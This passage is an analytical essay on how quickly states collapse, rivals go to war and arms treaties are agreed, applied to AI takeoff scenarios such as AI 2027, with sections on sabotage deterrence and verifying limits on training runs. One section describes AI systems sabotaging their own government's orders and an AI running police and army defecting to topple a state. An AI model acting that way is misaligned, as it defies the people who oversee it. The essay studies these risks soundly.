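The model has a serious weakness, which Slee (2012) describes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. Before an uprising, a country full of people hiding their views looks the same as a country full of contented people, so Slee argues that an observer can diagnose preference falsification only afterwards. Pollsters can sometimes detect it earlier, though, by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with and giving half of them a list with one extra statement that is dangerous to endorse openly. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who privately agree with that statement, but a government that fears the answer is unlikely to allow the poll.

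Slee also doubts that crowds are safe. *COU 4*, the University of Rochester's teaching notes on the model, gives the usual reason for thresholds, which is that a handful of protesters can get killed while a protester among thousands runs little risk. Slee answers that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. In June 1989, four months before the marches in Leipzig, the Chinese army fired on enormous protests in Beijing, and the government survived. Whether soldiers obey orders may matter more than whether a cascade of citizens joins the protests.

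Romania's communist government fell within weeks in 1989. In late November the Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as leader. In mid-December protests began in Timișoara when the authorities tried to evict a Hungarian pastor from his parish. The protests spread, and by Christmas Day a firing squad had shot Ceaușescu. In *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, Hall (2000) finds that the army's withdrawal of support was critical. The government's reputation for total control had kept people quiet, but it had also made officials complacent, so they were slow to react when a protest broke out. Hall thinks Romania's underlying problems better explain why the government fell than when or how it fell.

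Private opinion can also change within months, so sudden political shifts don't always come from people revealing views they had hidden. In March 1991, about 70 percent of Ukraine's voters supported keeping a reformed Soviet Union, and in December more than 90 percent supported independence. The ballots were secret, so social pressure can't explain much of the swing. Many voters must have changed their minds, or decided after the August coup attempt that a reformed union was no longer an option. This makes political upheaval within months more plausible.

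Researchers who study such models tend to find that cascades are fragile. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations meant to test Kuran's account of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026), cascades die at the start in populations of moderate or conformist people because too few are willing to act early. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) adds that such models are hard to check against real data because they depend on factors like identity and private preference. Macy and Evtushenko note that the same family of ideas has also informed studies of crime sprees, failed share offerings and audiences that start booing. Ideas this general can explain why a collapse was sudden, but they don't help predict whether or when one will happen.

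### The years before the fast phase

Political scientists call this uneven pace punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. Institutions resist pressure for years because leaders attend to only a few problems at a time and existing rules protect those who benefit from them. The institutions then change suddenly.

A critical juncture is a short period when the usual constraints loosen, so a choice can have effects that last for decades. East Germany had one in early 1990, when its people could still have chosen a reformed separate state. Once they had exchanged their money for West German marks in July, they could hardly go back.

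Each of the collapses had a long build-up:

| Case | Build-up | Fast phase | Left to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Foreign debt, and Soviet reform from 1985 | 328 days | Foreign troops leave in 1994 |
| Soviet Union | Republics claim sovereignty from November 1988 | 130 days | New Russian constitution in December 1993 |
| Syria | Civil war from March 2011 | 11 days | Interim constitution in March 2025 sets a five-year transition |

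The dates in the second column are partly a matter of judgment, because a historian who knows that a state collapsed can always find an earlier problem and call it the start. Tocqueville thought the French Revolution had been six generations in the making, yet on his own evidence Louis XVI did not see it coming. Kuran warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what anyone could have foreseen at the time.

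Pressure also doesn't have to end in collapse. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after it lost its Soviet patron in 1991, but the Communist Party kept power. Pressure doesn't determine when a government falls, either. Romania's fell just after the country had finished paying off its foreign debt. A build-up of pressure is best seen as making a fast phase possible, and many build-ups lead to nothing.

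### Collapse is quicker than construction

German unification was fast largely because West Germany already had a constitution and laws that the east could adopt. Article 23 of the constitution let other parts of Germany join, and the Saarland had used it in 1957. A different article provided for a new constitution for the whole nation. East German reformers drafted a constitution for their own state in the spring of 1990, but the newly elected parliament didn't take it up and later voted to join under Article 23. The formal talks on the Unification Treaty took only eight weeks, because for most subjects the treaty could extend West German law to the east and list the exceptions.

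Adopting an existing currency was likewise faster than creating a new one. East Germany adopted the West German mark 44 days after the two states signed their treaty. The members of the European Union signed a treaty to create a new currency in February 1992 and first used euro notes and coins in January 2002. However, they were also a dozen states bargaining as equals, whereas East Germany was joining a richer neighbour with four times as many people.

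Even so, much of the work of reunification came after October 3, 1990. East German factories suddenly had to compete in western marks, and their output fell to about half its 1989 level. A state agency took until the end of 1994 to sell or close East Germany's state-owned companies. The German parliament didn't move from Bonn to Berlin until 1999.

The aftermath was worse where no ready-made political order existed. Russia's president and parliament fought over who held power until October 1993, when tanks shelled the parliament building. In Syria, a caretaker government took over the day Assad fled, but fighting killed more than 10,000 people over the next ten months.

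France is the best counterexample. A revolt by settlers and army officers in French Algeria on May 13, 1958, brought down the Fourth Republic. Charles de Gaulle's new constitution took effect 144 days later, on October 4, and still governs France. But the civil service, courts and currency continued throughout, and voters approved the constitution in a single referendum.

In the ending of *AI 2027*, the fall of the Chinese government within weeks or months would have precedents, but a US-led world government would not. There is also no existing constitution, like West Germany's, that other countries could join. The scenario allows about two years after superintelligence to set up the world government, which would need superintelligent help to be ready that soon.

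### How often it happens

The best-known political collapses are well known because they were fast and complete. Kuran deliberately studies only revolutions that nobody expected, which helps explain how sudden collapse happens but is a poor guide to how common it is. In Belarus, for example, protesters filled the streets after a disputed election in 2020, but the president stayed in power. Communist parties in China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam have all outlasted the Soviet Union by decades.

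The fast cases of 1989 to 1991 are also linked, so for a forecaster, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania are closer to one example than to four. Gorbachev decided not to use the Soviet army to keep allied governments in power, which weakened most of them at once. People in each country then watched their neighbours succeed. Hall notes that news from abroad raised hopes even in Romania, where no Soviet troops were stationed.

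The political scientist Givel analysed revolutions that culminated in the twentieth century and found that few were short. Most of the successful ones took a long time, and others failed. This finding depends on how one dates the start of a revolution, since almost any revolution would be long if the build-up were included.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that national constitutions since 1789 had lasted 19 years on average, which implies roughly a 5 percent chance of replacement each year. But a ruler can replace a constitution and stay in office, and the average includes many new and unstable states.

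For the powers that matter most in an AI race, it is more useful to count only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Together they have had about 400 years of government since 1947. Three changes of political order stand out: China in 1949, France in 1958 and the Soviet Union in 1991. Russia's constitution of 1993 could make a fourth. That is a rate of 0.75 to 1 percent per country per year, which implies about a 4 to 6 percent chance of such a change in the United States or China over any three years. Three or four events are too few to give a precise rate, and China's change came at the end of a long civil war, so the rate for fast collapses is lower still. An AI takeoff might raise these odds a great deal, but a forecaster who expects that needs an argument about AI, because the historical rate alone is low.

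### What would count as a build-up for AI

A build-up to tighter government control of AI companies would consist of insiders saying openly that the present arrangement is dangerous, officials drafting plans and laws, and politicians finding that the issue wins support. All of this was happening by the autumn of 2026. In Kuran's terms, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had a low threshold for speaking out. Evan Hubinger was second, agreeing with him in public while still leading alignment research there. Senators and the White House followed within weeks. The pressure has grown much faster than the rules have changed, which is consistent with either a build-up or an alarm that fades.

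The collapse of a state would have different warning signs. In 1989 to 1991 and in Syria, they included debts the government couldn't pay, people leaving in large numbers, regions claiming sovereignty, soldiers unwilling to fight and foreign allies who had withdrawn their support. The AI disputes of 2026 produced none of these in the United States, where companies and officials fought through courts, contracts and bills. In China, outward calm is weak evidence either way, as it was in Iran in 1977. So the build-up to new controls on AI is probably under way, but there is little sign that either power is heading for collapse.

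A takeoff could create its own pressure, for example by putting millions of people out of work within a year. It could also bring down a government without a long build-up. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress large protests, and the government falls. In an ordinary dictatorship, thousands of officers each decide whether to obey, and each has a small weight in Kuran's model. If a single AI system ran the police and the army and carried half the total weight, its defection alone would raise open opposition from 10 percent to 60 percent, and most of the remaining people would follow, so the state could fall without any visible warning.

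The same concentration could work in the government's favour. Ceaușescu fell when his army stopped supporting him, and a ruler whose soldiers are loyal AIs wouldn't have that problem, however many people protested.

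## How quickly a race for AI could lead to war

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government starts to consider war about four months after American officials first draw up plans to strike Chinese data centres. China's leaders expect to be far weaker a few months later, so they consider a preventive war, meaning one fought to keep a rival from becoming stronger.

Four months is easily long enough for a race for AI to lead to war, since in 1914 a crisis turned into a world war in 37 days. It is much less certain that a government would attack. American leaders considered preventive attacks on two rivals during the Cold War and decided against both.

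### The argument for attacking first

The argument that a race for AI could lead to war has four premises:

1. A lead of a few months in AI could become permanent dominance.
2. The trailing state can see this coming.
3. The trailing state can't trust the leader's promises to hold back.
4. An attack could still stop the leader, but soon it will be too late.

If all four are true, the trailing state has a reason to attack while it still can. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this with the start of the nuclear age. A country that learns its rival will have nuclear weapons next year can give in or try to destroy the rival's programme. If the United States were three months ahead of China on the way to superintelligence, China might face the same choice and consider strikes on American data centres. Alexander adds that in the best case the same fear could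 lead to a deal.

But a lead in AI software doesn't immediately give a state a lead in weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure would let its owner coerce other states, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. The leader would dominate completely only if it could remove that threat, for example with a reliable missile defence or a way to find every submarine. Such systems probably require building sensors, interceptors and factories, so a trailing state's nuclear weapons might protect it for many months after its rival built superintelligence. That weakens the case for a desperate attack in the last weeks of the race, though the trailing state couldn't be sure how long its protection would last.

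Leaders also have little reason to risk a war over superintelligence if they doubt that today's AI will lead to it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China is likely to follow American AI closely, because American projects probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But the paper also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

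Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race makes war more likely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. So convincing leaders that superintelligence is near might make them more careful with their own AI, but also more frightened of their rival's. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence"), doubt could either add to the pressure to act early or put leaders off taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

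### Why a promise isn't enough

The argument rests on a theory by the political scientist James Fearon. Because war harms both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to bluff about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. Fearon traces preventive war to this commitment problem.

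In his model, a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, share something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period onwards, war costs B an amount *c*, and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. B attacks when

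δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

In other words, B attacks if its coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war.

Suppose a period is a year and δ is 0.9, which makes permanent possession of everything in dispute worth ten times one year's possession. A has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and B loses the equivalent of one year's possession by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If A's chance rises to 80 percent next year, fighting then will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, so A won't have to leave B more than that. The most A can give B in the meantime is everything for this year, which is worth 1. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B, which is less than 4, so B attacks now.

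A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, which is better than war for both. A could promise this split, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

| A's later chance of winning | When the change comes | Value to B of war now | Value to B of the best peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | In a year | 4 | 4.15 |
| 80% | In a year | 4 | 1.9 |
| 80% | In three months | 4 | About 1.2 |

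If the shift in power is small, as in the first row, A can offer B enough to avoid war. If it is large and only three months away, A has very little time to compensate B. A fast takeoff therefore makes the problem worse by making the shift both larger and sooner. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie the other commitment problems that Fearon describes.

In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade later. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to superintelligence. Countries normally keep treaties partly because others can punish them for cheating, but nobody could punish a country with a decisive advantage. The essay gives a country that built superintelligence alone a more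 than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. AI also creates the problem of private information, because satellites can show a data centre's size but not the algorithms running inside it.

War looks attractive in the example partly because the assumed losses are small. With an 80 percent chance for A next year, attacking stops being worthwhile for B once its losses from war exceed four years' worth of everything in dispute. B could easily lose more than the whole stake in a nuclear war, and would then do better to accept even a very bad peace. The argument that the race could lead to war between the United States and China must therefore also assume either that the attacker believes it can keep the fighting limited or that it thinks losing the race would be about as bad as a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, pointing to the Cold War slogan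 "Better dead than Red".

### July 1914 and October 1962

Thirty-seven days passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria on June 28, 1914, and Britain's entry into the First World War on August 4. For most of that time, little happened in public. Austria-Hungary secured Germany's support in early July but didn't send Serbia an ultimatum until July 23, and five great powers were at war twelve days later.

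German leaders had a preventive motive because they feared what Russia could demand once it finished expanding its army, which it was due to do by 1917. Fearon doubts that this motive caused the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way, but fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to risk war. In an AI race, fear of falling behind might likewise turn a quarrel over Taiwan or a cyberattack into something more dangerous.

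The Cuban missile crisis was even shorter. On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of which could reach Washington. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, and then announced a naval blockade. On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

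The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis cover only its most dangerous part. Kennedy didn't lift the blockade until November 20, and the agreements meant to prevent another such crisis came the following year. He said afterwards that if he and his advisers had needed to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently. They could deliberate in secret for six days because not all the missiles were ready and the Soviets didn't know he had discovered them. In an AI crisis, leaders who believed that each week of delay would set their research back by months might not take six days to decide.

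### How long crises usually last

The crises of 1914 and 1962 are a poor guide to the typical crisis because they are famous partly for their speed. The International Crisis Behavior project has compiled a list of crises from 1918 onwards. Under its definition, a crisis begins when the leaders of one state first perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*). It ends when the leaders of the last state involved see these return towards normal.

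Chiba and Johnson (2019) used these data in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* to study 255 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which at least two states confronted each other. The crises lasted from 2 to 1,462 days. The median was 70 days, but a few very long crises raised the average to about 146.

Crises in which states formed a coalition to threaten force together lasted 241 days on average, compared with 120 for other crises. Allies must bargain among themselves before bargaining with an opponent, and the opponent must work out what they will jointly accept. After trying to correct for the kinds of crises that attract coalitions, Chiba and Johnson estimate that a coalition adds about 284 days. A confrontation between the United States and China could well be long too, because Japan, Taiwan and other American partners would have a great deal at stake.

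A typical crisis of 70 days would take up only about a fifth to a quarter of the nine to thirteen months that *AI 2027* allows for its takeoff, so a crisis could start, peak and end before superintelligence arrives. The figures don't measure how long a crisis takes to become a war, though, because many crises end without one and others begin with an attack.

The events in a crisis give some clue to its length. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on written accounts of 475 crises to predict how much of each account remained, measured in narrative steps rather than days. New alliances, changes of leader and ultimatums tended to come well before the end, while mediation, retreats and even decisive battles tended to come near it. They argue that events that create uncertainty prolong a crisis, while fighting helps end it by showing both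 sides who is likely to win.

These are correlations, and mediators may arrive when a crisis is winding down anyway. But if the explanation is right, a takeoff would be a bad time for a crisis, because each new AI model would change the balance of power and neither side would know by how much. Chiba and Johnson also cite research finding that longer crises are more likely to turn violent. Wargames about AI have often escalated within a few turns, but they are weaker evidence than real crises because they compress time.

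### Two attacks that the United States decided against

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some leading intellectuals thought the country should use its monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first.

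American leaders disagreed. In April 1950 a secret policy review, NSC 68, rejected preventive war, arguing that atomic bombing alone wouldn't make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower's government also rejected preventive war in 1954.

Alexander writes that America could have attacked the Soviet Union in 1947 and won automatically, and that "the logic is sound" even though acting on it would have been monstrous. But that follows only if the bomb was decisive, and in 1947 the United States had only about a dozen, while the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe. A government with the world's only superintelligence might likewise need years to make its advantage usable, or might still suffer terrible losses if it used it.

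The United States next considered attacking China. From about 1960, American officials expected China to build a nuclear bomb, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling the programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping it, but the Soviets were not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one on October 16, and less than eight years later an American president visited Beijing.

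These decisions are evidence that leaders can see a rival rising and choose not to attack, even when it cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. But they are only two cases, and the stakes were smaller than in the AI argument. China's first bomb left American power and the American nuclear arsenal intact. Officials also had about four years to study the problem, consult other governments and get used to the idea of a nuclear China. A nine-month takeoff would give leaders much less time to calm down.

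### Osirak and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would help Iraq build a bomb. The bombing took about two minutes, but it followed more than seven months of planning and hesitation after the Israeli cabinet approved the raid in principle in October 1980. Iraq then began a larger, secret weapons programme, which ended only after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991.

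Iran's nuclear programme was in dispute for more than twenty years before the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28, 2026. They had already bombed its nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025. As with Osirak, the build-up took far longer than the opening strikes.

AI made those strikes faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September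 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision on each strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). At such a pace, checking each target carefully requires many people working in parallel with up-to-date information.

Faster targeting didn't bring a quick end to the war. It was still being fought on May 13, its 74th day, when freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) examined it. Among past wars that lasted at least that long, the median total length was 261 days, and 80 percent ended between day 95 and day 1,752. AI can shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, but it doesn't make an enemy government give in. A compressed scenario can therefore reasonably include a very fast first day of war, but there is much less reason to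 expect the war to end during the takeoff.

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it came under attack. The United States and China both have them, so these two cases are weak evidence that either country would attack the other's data centres.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the training data company Scale AI, think that states could stop one another without a war. They expect that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that no state will try if all of them know this. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI powers.

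*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe. A state would start by spying on the rival project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for instance by getting an insider to tamper with training data. After that it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because AI projects are so easy to hack. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help a saboteur stay hidden.

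The leader could try to protect itself by building data centres deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

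If this worked, it would slow the takeoff and give diplomats more time. It could start without a long negotiation, since each state could make the threat by itself. But a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it.

### What a saboteur would have to know

The critique *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would be unreliable and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Missiles were either in Cuba or not, whereas AI research speeds up gradually, and a progress multiplier of 5 looks much like one of 4. A government that attacked too early would start a needless conflict, but waiting for certainty might take too long. Outsiders took about a year to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. Spies might be quicker, but they would also report rumours and exaggerations. Perry World House and RAND's *The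 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), to which Fearon contributed, asks whether this ambiguous period might be more dangerous than the race itself.

An attacker would also have to hit enough targets, and according to the same critique there could be hundreds. Copies of a model's weights and algorithms can survive in other buildings, so destroying data centres mainly destroys chips. If an attack destroyed 80 percent of a country's AI chips, the country would have a fifth as much computing power for experiments and could run a fifth as many AI researchers. If progress depends equally on both, as in Cotra's simple formula, it would slow to a fifth of its former speed. A project with a multiplier of 25 would still have a multiplier of 5, and the attack would give its government a strong reason to hurry.

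*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence but also predicts that it would slow AI rather than stop it for good. It raises the concern that if companies learn to defend themselves against hackers and insiders, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which is far more likely to start a war. Better security at AI companies, which almost everyone recommends, could therefore make this form of deterrence less stable.

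Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably reply to part of this that sabotage can discourage a government from betting everything on one giant project even if it sometimes fails. But that is a stronger reason to think rivals would interfere than to think they would keep their interference within limits.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions also count against racing. If American leaders race because they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they should expect Chinese leaders to believe it too, and to act on it. Katzke and Futerman see the race as a problem of trust, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

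### Fears at home

All of these arguments treat each country as a single player whose main worry is the other one. In a July 2026 critique of *AI 2040*, a consultant to the AI Futures Project questions this. The project paid for the critique but didn't review it before publication. The consultant expects AI to disrupt both countries from within well before superintelligence. American Republicans and Democrats would each fear the other's use of AI, and the Chinese Communist Party would fear losing control of the population. Leaders with such worries might slow AI down whatever the other country did.

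The critique draws on the Cold War, when divisions over civil rights and the Vietnam War kept the United States from competing with the Soviet Union as hard as a united country could have. The consultant thinks von Neumann reasoned about the two superpowers too abstractly and overlooked the practical obstacles and ordinary caution that kept them from war. Advice like his could have helped bring about the conflict he expected. Writers who assume that the United States and China must race may be making the same mistake. The consultant thinks it is far from settled whether the two countries will end up in a disastrous race.

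The long peace between the superpowers supports this critique, though not conclusively. Von Neumann was wrong that waiting would lead to nuclear war, but the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in one. Events in the United States in 2026 also fit the critique fairly well. The September alarm began when an American researcher accused American companies, and it had little to do with China.

But fear of unrest at home can also make leaders more willing to go to war. Austrian and German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they worried that a stronger Russia would stir up the Slavs inside Austria-Hungary. Chinese leaders could similarly come to fear that American superintelligence might help their own people overthrow them, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

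## How quickly rivals can agree a treaty and check it

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, eleven months pass between the first sketches of a US-China treaty and the treaty itself, and replacing the chips takes several more months. Real rivals have sometimes reached agreement much faster. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote a ban on most nuclear tests in ten days. In September 2013, the United States and Russia agreed in three days on how to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

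Those negotiators were able to move quickly because others had already done much of the hard work, or because they left out the hardest part. A treaty to limit AI research would have less earlier work to draw on and would depend heavily on inspection.

### From the first talks to the first inspection

An agreement usually passes through five stages. Governments open talks, settle a text and sign it. The agreement then enters into force, usually after each government has ratified it. For the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In the final stage, verification is working and each side can check that the others are keeping the agreement. News reports of a "deal" often refer to one of the first three stages.

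| Agreement | Talks open | Text agreed or signed | Takes effect | Checking begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 12, 1921 | February 6, 1922 | August 17, 1923 | No inspections |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 31, 1958 | July 25, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | No inspections |
| INF Treaty | November 30, 1981 | December 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | July 1988 |
| Bush and Gorbachev's nuclear cuts | No talks | September 27 and October 5, 1991 | No treaty | No inspections |
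| New START | May 2009 | April 8, 2010 | February 5, 2011 | April 2011 |
| Syrian chemical weapons deal | September 12, 2013 | September 14, 2013 | October 14, 2013 | October 1, 2013 |
| Iran nuclear deal | October 2003 | July 14, 2015 | January 16, 2016 | Inspectors already there |

The INF Treaty got rid of American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

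The test ban took almost five years to agree, counting from the first round of talks, though the last round took only ten days. The eleven months in *AI 2027* run from the first sketches of a treaty, so the five-year count is the fairer comparison.

Ratification is less of an obstacle to a fast timetable than it looks, because governments can act before a treaty binds them. Inspectors reached Damascus two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II arms treaty, but both superpowers mostly kept to its limits until 1986. The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment that President Obama never sent to the Senate as a treaty. That saved time but also made the deal easy to abandon, and President Trump left it in May 2018, less than three years after negotiators finished it.

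### Why some talks took days

By July 1963 the test-ban negotiators knew where they disagreed. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban eleven months earlier. The worst dispute was over underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. So the negotiators left underground tests out. Each side could detect explosions in the air or under water with its own aircraft and instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis, nine months earlier, had also made both leaders keen to agree on something.

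The negotiators who dealt with Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 could use an existing treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 after more than a decade of negotiation, already listed the banned chemicals and set the rules for inspection, and an organisation in The Hague had trained inspectors. Syria only had to join, and it had a strong reason to, because the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus on August 21.

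In 1991, after about three weeks of private planning, President Bush announced without negotiating that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from land bases abroad. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. Bush wanted most of the American cuts whether or not Moscow matched them, so he had little need to inspect anything first.

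The Washington conference had to satisfy five naval powers, which normally slows talks. But the American secretary of state opened it by proposing which battleships each of the three largest navies should scrap, many by name, so the delegates had a specific proposal to debate from the first day. Battleships take years to build and are almost impossible to hide, which made inspections unnecessary. The Americans were also secretly reading Japan's telegrams and knew how small a share of the tonnage Japan would accept.

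Few of these advantages would carry over to a treaty that halted AI research. New START is a closer comparison, because it covered weapons that both sides cared about intensely and set out detailed inspections, with a 17-page treaty and a 165-page protocol. Negotiating it took almost eleven months, about as long as the diplomats take in *AI 2027*, and the Senate vote and other formalities took another ten. But both presidents wanted the treaty, and the two countries had already inspected each other's missiles for fifteen years under START I, which had itself taken nine years to negotiate. To agree an AI treaty with real inspections in eleven months, negotiators would have to match the pace of New START with nothing like START I to build on.

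### What the quick deals left out

After the 1963 treaty, the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, and each carried out more tests than it had before. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. The Washington treaty capped total battleship tonnage but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers, and the powers needed another treaty in 1930.

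The Syrian deal is the most worrying precedent. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, nine months after the deal. That was an achievement in the middle of a civil war, but the inspectors worked mainly from Syria's own declaration, which was incomplete. In April 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. After Assad's fall, the inspectors' organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have played a part in the programme.

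An AI agreement reached in a hurry would probably also start with governments declaring their data centres. Inspectors would visit the sites on the list, which might omit the most important ones.

### The usual pace

Most agreements take longer than the famous quick ones. Freund and McDaniel (2016), in *How Long Does It Take to Conclude a Trade Agreement With the US?*, examined 20 American trade deals. On average, the two sides signed a year and a half after talks began, and the deal took effect more than three and a half years after they began, so more than half of the time came after signing. Trade deals are only a rough comparison for an AI treaty, because trade partners are usually on friendly terms and nobody fears that a few months of cheating on tariffs could be fatal.

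Averages of this kind also leave out talks that fail. NATO and the Soviet bloc met in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 to discuss cutting their troops in central Europe, but did not reach an agreement. New talks with a different mandate opened a month later, and twenty months after that the same countries signed a treaty on tanks, artillery and aircraft that went much further than anything in the old talks.

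The difference was mostly political. Gorbachev had decided he wanted smaller armies, and the Soviet hold on eastern Europe was collapsing. The length of a negotiation seems to depend more on what leaders want than on how complicated the subject is, which is a reason not to read much into average negotiation times. It also gives some support to compressed scenarios, since a frightening enough AI incident could change what leaders want within days.

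### What an AI treaty would have to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary, meant to save future negotiators the work of drafting. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which might take decades.

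The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, or FLOP. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. The ceiling is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so a developer could go on running it but couldn't train its equal from scratch. Inspectors would have to keep track of four things:

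| What they check | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, compulsory reports, tracking of new production | Finding chips that companies have already sold |
| Data centres | Spying, electricity use, informers, surprise visits | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Inspectors with constant access to the chips, later devices inside the chips | Telling training apart from the normal running of an AI |
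| Research | Legal bans and several kinds of monitoring | Ideas need no special equipment |

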